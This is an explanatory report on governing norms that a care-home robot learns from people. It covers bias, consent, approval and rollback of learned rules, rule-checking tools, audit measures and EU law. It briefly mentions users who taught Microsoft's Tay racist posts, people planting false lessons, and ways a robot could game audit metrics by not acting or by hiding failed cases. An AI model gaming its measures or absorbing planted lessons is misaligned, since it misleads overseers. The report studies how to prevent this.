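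People's reasons for their ratings of a robot's actions can help a model predict those ratings. Doğan and colleagues had GPT-4o score the actions from written descriptions of the scenes, and its scores correlated with people's at 0.34. A second network then corrected the scores. The best correction without the raters' reasons, such as "the robot is too close" or "the people are busy", had an error of 1.21. Adding the reasons reduced the error to 1.09. These reasons came from the same raters whose scores the network was trying to predict, so a robot would have to ask people for their reasons to get this improvement.

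A care home could keep each person's rating separately, with their name and reason, and average the ratings only for behaviour that affects everybody in the same way. It shouldn't average ratings for greetings, because the robot can greet the residents who gave greetings a 5 and pass the others silently.

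## Approving, testing and undoing a learned rule

A norm is what people in a community expect of each other, and those expectations can be unfair or privately unpopular. So even when the care-home robot has learned a norm accurately, somebody has to judge whether the robot should follow it before it becomes a lasting rule.

### Seven troubles with following norms

Faithfully following a norm can go wrong in at least seven ways. The norm may favour one group, be paternalistic, or suit only the majority. People may privately dislike it, follow it out of habit, or have started to abandon it. The robot itself may have caused the norm.

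Learned norms reflect the biases of the people who supply them. Suppose a company in western Europe asks local service workers how a receptionist robot should behave, and the workers say it should ask visitors to uncover their faces. Most visitors can comply by taking off their sunglasses, but a Muslim woman who wears a veil has good reason to object. Consulting a wider range of people helps, though no panel can represent every future visitor. A stronger safeguard is to let the robot learn norms only for its own conduct, so that it never enforces a dress code.

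That limit also prevents some paternalism, or restricting people's choices for their own good. A robot that ignored any command containing a swear word would force its users to speak as its manufacturer thought proper. In the care home, staff and family might want the robot to comment on a resident's diet. John Stuart Mill argued that people may restrict someone's choices only to prevent harm to others, and on this view the robot would need the resident's own consent.

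Letting users vote on a robot's norms can leave a minority with nothing, a danger Alexis de Tocqueville saw in democracy. If seven residents want the robot to be silent in the lounge in the evening and five enjoy its chatter, a majority vote silences it every night. Four quiet evenings a week and three talkative ones would give both groups some of what they want. Majorities can also be prejudiced. If most residents wanted the robot to serve one neighbour last because of her accent, their agreement would not make the norm acceptable. A home needs a short list of behaviours that no learned rule may permit, however popular, and discrimination should be on it.

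A norm can survive even when most people privately dislike it, because each believes the others support it. Psychologists call this pluralistic ignorance. Deborah Prentice and Dale Miller found it among students who disliked heavy drinking but thought their friends approved of it. Residents might likewise eat in silence because each thinks the others want quiet. A robot that learned by watching them would stay silent too and reinforce the mistake. Staff can check for this by asking each resident privately whether she would mind conversation at meals and whether she thinks the others would. If 15 out of 20 wouldn't mind but most think the others would, the norm has little real support. A paper ballot is probably better than having the robot ask, since residents may suspect that the robot reports to the staff.

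People also keep following norms that they have openly agreed to give up, because changing a habit takes effort. Staff who believe in equal treatment might still choose a male voice for a robot that gives instructions and a female voice for one that serves tea. The same staff would rate both choices favourably. Whoever approves a rule should therefore check it against the home's written policies as well as people's reactions. A robot that departs from the habit may irritate some people, which is worth accepting for fairness but not for something trivial.

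Outdated norms are hard to identify partly because the first people to abandon a norm look just like people breaking it. When the first office workers stopped wearing ties, many colleagues presumably thought it was bad manners. A robot that copies everyone who departs from a norm will offend people, but one that waits too long helps to preserve the old norm. The best available remedy is to give each learned norm a review date, when staff decide whether it still holds.

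Finally, the robot can change the norms it is learning. Voice assistants respond best to short commands, and some researchers report that regular users begin to speak that way to other people. In the care home, residents might stop greeting each other because the robot does it for them. The robot would then detect few greetings and infer that nobody expects them. Staff can record the customs before the robot arrives and compare them with how people behave on days when it is out of service. Staff then have to ask people whether they like the change, because software can't determine that.

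These are reasons to review what a robot learns, but not to build one without norms. When the robot meets a resident, it must speak or stay silent, and either default reflects somebody's expectations. Malle and colleagues also argue that people will not trust robots that ignore norms.

### False lessons and honest disagreements

Some people will teach a robot the wrong thing on purpose. In March 2016, Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay within a day of launching it on Twitter, after users got it to post racist messages. A visiting grandchild might teach the care-home robot a rude nickname for a resident. More seriously, a tired night worker might tell it that a demanding resident wants no more visits. Because that rule would benefit the worker but harm the resident, the person who requests a rule should not also approve it, and staff should tell anyone it affects.

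The robot can also be more cautious about some kinds of lesson than others. She could lose a lot of sleep if it wrongly learns that she likes to be woken at six, but would miss only a few greetings if it wrongly learns that she likes quiet. So the robot can provisionally accept a lesson that makes it less sociable, but should wait for approval before it does something new. It should also wait if a lesson would weaken a safety duty or a standing instruction, much as CRAFT bars learned rules from relaxing declared ones.

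Automatic tests do not catch every false lesson. For example, Hyk and Saisubramanian's check on past decisions let through some revisions based on false answers. Requiring several people to agree would stop a lone prankster, but not a family acting together.

Honest people can also give a robot contradictory instructions. For example, one nurse tells it to announce itself at bedroom doors, and another tells it to enter silently. The robot should first check whether the nurses work different shifts, since both can be right if one was describing the day and the other the night. It should then check whether they were talking about different residents. If they disagree about the same resident at the same hour, a manager has to choose, because obeying the latest instruction would make the rule depend on who was on shift.

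Malle and colleagues propose something similar for the period before deployment. The robot would compare feedback from all its teachers, point out inconsistencies and ask for clarification. They suggest this might also help people notice biases and contradictions in their own norms.

### From a correction to a lasting rule

Suppose several residents have objected to the robot's greetings in the lounge, and its software proposes a rule against greeting anyone aloud there in the afternoon. The home could handle corrections like these as follows:

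1. The robot obeys a temporary exception for one person at once, provided that person may suspend the duty, and gives the exception an end date.
2. It puts any lasting change to a shared rule in a queue.
3. Software checks the queued rule for conflicts with existing rules and for redundancy.
4. Software replays past cases to show what the rule would have changed.
5. A named member of staff accepts, edits or rejects the rule.
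6. The system logs the decision together with the signal that led to it.
7. The system keeps the old version so that staff can restore it.

Everyone who objects to the robot's behaviour gets a personal exception straight away, so it need not keep offending them while the shared rule waits for staff review, which can take a few days.

### Checking a new rule against the old ones

Calinescu and colleagues describe two tools that check rules written in SLEEC, the "when … then … unless" language. SLEEC-TK translates the rules into a mathematical model in which time passes in ticks, then compares them in pairs by searching the possible sequences of events. Two rules conflict if no robot could always obey both, and one is redundant if obeying the other always means obeying it too. LEGOS-SLEEC translates the whole set of rules into logic, so it can also find problems that arise only from several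 rules together.

Silva Junior and colleagues used LEGOS-SLEEC to find the earlier conflict over tracking a patient outdoors. It arises only when a rule takes effect in the middle of a job. In plain language, the two rules were:

- When the system has applied the patient's consent to partial tracking, it must not track her vital signs outdoors.
- When the system starts an outdoor tracking task, it must be tracking within 300 seconds.

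Suppose the task starts at 10:00 and the patient's new consent takes effect at 10:02. The first rule then forbids the system to track at all, but the second requires it to be tracking by 10:05. Each rule is sensible alone, and a test in which the patient never changed her mind would have missed the conflict.

The care-home robot could have the same trouble if it must finish any room within half an hour of starting and it receives the ban on afternoon vacuuming at 15:10, partway through a room. An "unless" clause could release it from the deadline.

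When a learned rule is reported as redundant, it is better for staff to keep it and mark it as such than to delete it. Suppose one resident has asked the robot not to greet her in the east corridor after lunch, and the home later makes that hour silent for everyone. Her exception is now redundant, but if staff delete it and the home later drops the general rule, the robot will start greeting her again.

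LEGOS-SLEEC can also check whether rules stop the robot from doing something it must remain able to do. For example, if staff specify that it must always be able to give a spoken reminder to a resident who cannot read its screen, the tool would report a rule of complete silence in the lounge as too restrictive. Staff can also list outcomes to avoid, such as waking a sleeping resident, and the tool looks for ways the rules would still allow those outcomes.

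Neither tool can check whether residents welcome a greeting or whether the robot has correctly recognised the lounge. Both also need explicit rules, so a person or a language model would first have to translate a plain-language note into SLEEC. A retrained neural network contains no separate rule to check. Calinescu and colleagues consider it an open problem to keep the guarantees from such checks while a deployed system changes its rules, and they lack a criterion for deciding when a set of rules is complete. The home should at least rerun the check on the whole list after every change.

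### Replaying past cases

A replay shows how many welcome actions a proposed rule would have prevented along with the unwelcome ones. Suppose the log contains 200 afternoon greetings in the lounge, of which residents welcomed 150, ignored 38 and objected to 12. A rule of silence all afternoon would have prevented all 12 objections but lost the 150 welcome greetings. A narrower rule of silence during telephone calls might have prevented 10 objections and lost only 3 welcome greetings, so few managers would choose the broader rule.

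Replaying the log works for rules that stop the robot from doing something, because the log records how people reacted when the robot did it. It cannot test a new behaviour, such as singing on birthdays, which needs a short trial with a member of staff watching. If the home's customs changed on a known date, the replay should leave out earlier cases.

### Asking someone to approve the rule

The approver needs to see the proposed rule, the words or behaviour that prompted it, and some of the cases it would change. A yes-or-no question alone could produce a misleading yes. Malle and colleagues showed 100 people pictures of four places and asked some whether various actions were required there and others whether actions were prohibited. Half of the actions on each list were norms that earlier participants had named for that place, and the other half came from other places. People recognised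 nearly all of the place's own requirements, but they also accepted about half of those from elsewhere. They were much worse at telling the place's own prohibitions from those of other places.

Many of the rules a care-home robot learns will be prohibitions, and a manager who is asked only "Should the robot be silent in the lounge?" might approve one that nobody there wants. Asking her to choose between a broad and a narrow version of the rule, or to judge three recorded cases, might work better, but neither method has been tested for this purpose.

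The home also has to decide which changes need approval. Malle and colleagues suggest a threshold for the strength of a norm, such as 0.5 on their scale, below which the robot consults a supervisor before it trades one norm off against another. The greeting norm might have a strength of only 0.3, so a nurse could spend much of her day on minor questions of courtesy. A more practical threshold would depend on how many people a rule affects and how much harm a mistake would do. Reviewing seven rules a week at three minutes each would take 21 minutes. A busy manager may still approve rules without reading them, which an auditor can test for by occasionally adding an obviously bad proposal.

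### Undoing a rule

Removing a learned rule from a neural network is harder than deleting a sentence from a list. Engineers who keep a copy of the network from Monday can restore it on Friday, but they will lose everything else it learned that week. They could instead retrain Monday's copy on all the week's examples except the bad ones. This difficulty is another reason to store important exceptions as separate rules.

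Engineers should also check the evidence the robot collected under a bad rule, especially if the rule kept the robot silent. Each logged case should record which version of the rules was in force, so that engineers can exclude the affected cases. The log also shows who complained about what, so the home should limit access to it and, where possible, store the words of a complaint instead of video.

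### Which steps have evidence behind them

| Step | Published evidence | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate exceptions | In LUDIUS, leading models changed course mid-action about 88% of the time | Simulated household |
| Queue for shared rules | None, design advice | – |
| Consistency check | Kolyakov and colleagues' tool helped to find 40 problems in 233 rules | People wrote the rules, no robot learned them |
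| Replay | Hyk and Saisubramanian's check rejected 25 of 33 revisions based on false answers | Simulated user |
| Approval by a named person | Three specialists settled a conflict in Silva Junior and colleagues' study | No patients or care staff took part |
| Log of signals and decisions | None, design advice | – |
| Reversal | De Sanctis and colleagues' software lets engineers replace rules while a robot works | No test of undoing a learned rule |

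None of these studies tested the whole procedure, so a home that adopts it should measure the results.

### Measures for a buyer or auditor

A manufacturer's claim that its robot "adapts to your residents" is hard to check. Five measures would make it more specific, but each has a loophole:

| Measure | How to count it | How a poor robot could score well |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated offences after a correction | Repetitions, as a share of the chances to repeat | By no longer acting at all |
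| Useful actions wrongly dropped | Withheld actions that people wanted, as a share of a sample | By ignoring corrections |
| Time to adapt | Chances to act between the first signal and the last offence | By leaving out cases in which it never adapted |
| Recovery after a one-time exception | Share of exceptions after which the old behaviour returns when it should | By never granting difficult exceptions |
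| Questions per week | Spoken and on-screen questions to each resident and member of staff | By guessing |

A buyer should ask for all five, since a robot can improve one score while worsening another. Lim and colleagues' tests of AdaHome already include versions of the third and fourth.

Wrongly dropped actions are the hardest to count because people rarely complain about them. An auditor could pick 50 occasions on which the robot withheld a greeting and ask the residents whether they would have liked one. Even if every answer is no, the share of all withheld greetings that residents would have liked could still be as much as 6%, using the usual 95% confidence limit. With a sample of ten, it could be as much as 26%.

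An average can also hide one badly treated person. Suppose 40 residents have each corrected the robot, and it then has ten chances with each of them to repeat the offence. If it does so eight times in those 400 chances, the average repeat rate is only 2%. But if all eight involve the same woman, the rate for her is 80%. The buyer should therefore ask for the highest rate for any one resident as well as the average.

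An acceptance test could cover most of this in two weeks. The auditor announces one change of procedure, has a resident ask for one temporary exception, and has a visitor without authority try to teach a false rule, which the robot should never add to its stored list.

### What EU law will require

The European Union's AI Act and its 2023 Machinery Regulation both affect robots that keep learning after sale. The AI Act's main duties apply to "high-risk" systems, and the version adopted in 2024 includes two provisions for those that keep learning.

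Article 15 requires developers to eliminate the risk of feedback loops, in which a system's biased outputs influence its later inputs, or to reduce that risk as far as possible. They must also take measures against any loops that remain. A robot is in such a loop if it goes silent and then treats the absence of complaints as evidence that it should stay silent.

Under Article 43, a high-risk system normally needs a new conformity assessment, the formal check that it meets the legal requirements, after a substantial modification. Changes that result from learning do not count as substantial modifications if the provider specified them at the first assessment and described them in the technical documentation. For example, a manufacturer might declare that its robot can learn whom to greet and how loudly to speak, within stated limits. The robot could then learn to greet one resident softly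 without a new assessment.

In July 2026, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) stopped most of the AI Act's requirements from applying directly to AI that is high-risk because it is part of a machine. Instead, the European Commission must add corresponding requirements to the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. These must reflect the section of the AI Act that contains Article 15, and the Act's articles on quality management, logs, monitoring after sale and incident reports.

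Article 43 is not on that list, so machines may not get an identical provision on planned changes. But the Machinery Regulation's definition of a substantial modification excludes changes that the manufacturer foresaw or planned, which could have a similar effect. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), from a French organisation that follows occupational risks in Europe, points out that the practical effect will depend on what the Commission writes.

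The Machinery Regulation already has rules for "self-evolving behaviour". According to the European Parliament, if a machine-learning system with fully or partly self-evolving behaviour ensures a safety function, an outside body must assess the safety component or machine that contains it. Draft minutes by MEG (2026), the EU's expert group on machinery, confirm that manufacturers in these categories cannot certify their own products. Under the regulation's safety requirements, neither the machine nor its operators may change settings or rules in a way that could create a hazard, even while the machine is learning.

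These rules would cover a care-home robot that learned how close to people it could drive before stopping, but not one that learned whom to greet, because a greeting has no safety function. A manufacturer therefore has a legal reason, as well as a practical one, to keep what the robot learns about manners separate from the software that prevents collisions.

It is less clear whether "self-evolving" includes a model that learned only in the factory. Intertek (2025) argues that it does, because the unpredictability comes from training, whether or not the model keeps learning. But Intertek is a testing company that would gain business from that reading. The ordinary meaning of "evolving" also suggests continuing change. The Commission's guide to the regulation, which the machine-safety firm IBF Solutions expects in the last quarter of 2026, may settle the question. Either reading covers a safety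 component that learns after sale.

A robot that infers annoyance from someone's face may also fall under the AI Act directly. The Act lists emotion recognition as a high-risk use in its own right, and the *Digital Omnibus* exempts only AI that is high-risk because of the product it belongs to. Articles 15 and 43 could therefore apply to that software even inside a machine. A provider that concludes its system is not high-risk must document that assessment before sale, according to the text in Hannes Snellman's *CHAPTER III*. A robot that relied on spoken requests and a stop button would be simpler to approve and easier to correct.

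| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 27 July 2026 | The *Digital Omnibus* came into force |
| 20 January 2027 | The Machinery Regulation replaces the older Machinery Directive, as the European Commission confirms |
| 2 September 2027 | Deadline for the Commission's guidance on monitoring after sale, with a voluntary template |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for listed uses, including emotion recognition |
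| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for AI in products, and the deadline for the new machinery requirements |

Monitoring after sale matters particularly for learned rules, and the European Commission's *Recital 155* cites systems' continued learning as one reason to require it. A manufacturer could include the five audit measures in its monitoring plan, since repeated offences and wrongly dropped actions would show whether learning was making the robot worse.

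Under the AI Act, a manufacturer that has lawfully sold at least one unit of a high-risk system before the relevant date can keep selling the same model without meeting the new duties until it significantly changes the design. Adding a greeting exception to a list made for such exceptions would hardly count as a design change, but replacing the list with a network that retrains itself every night probably would.
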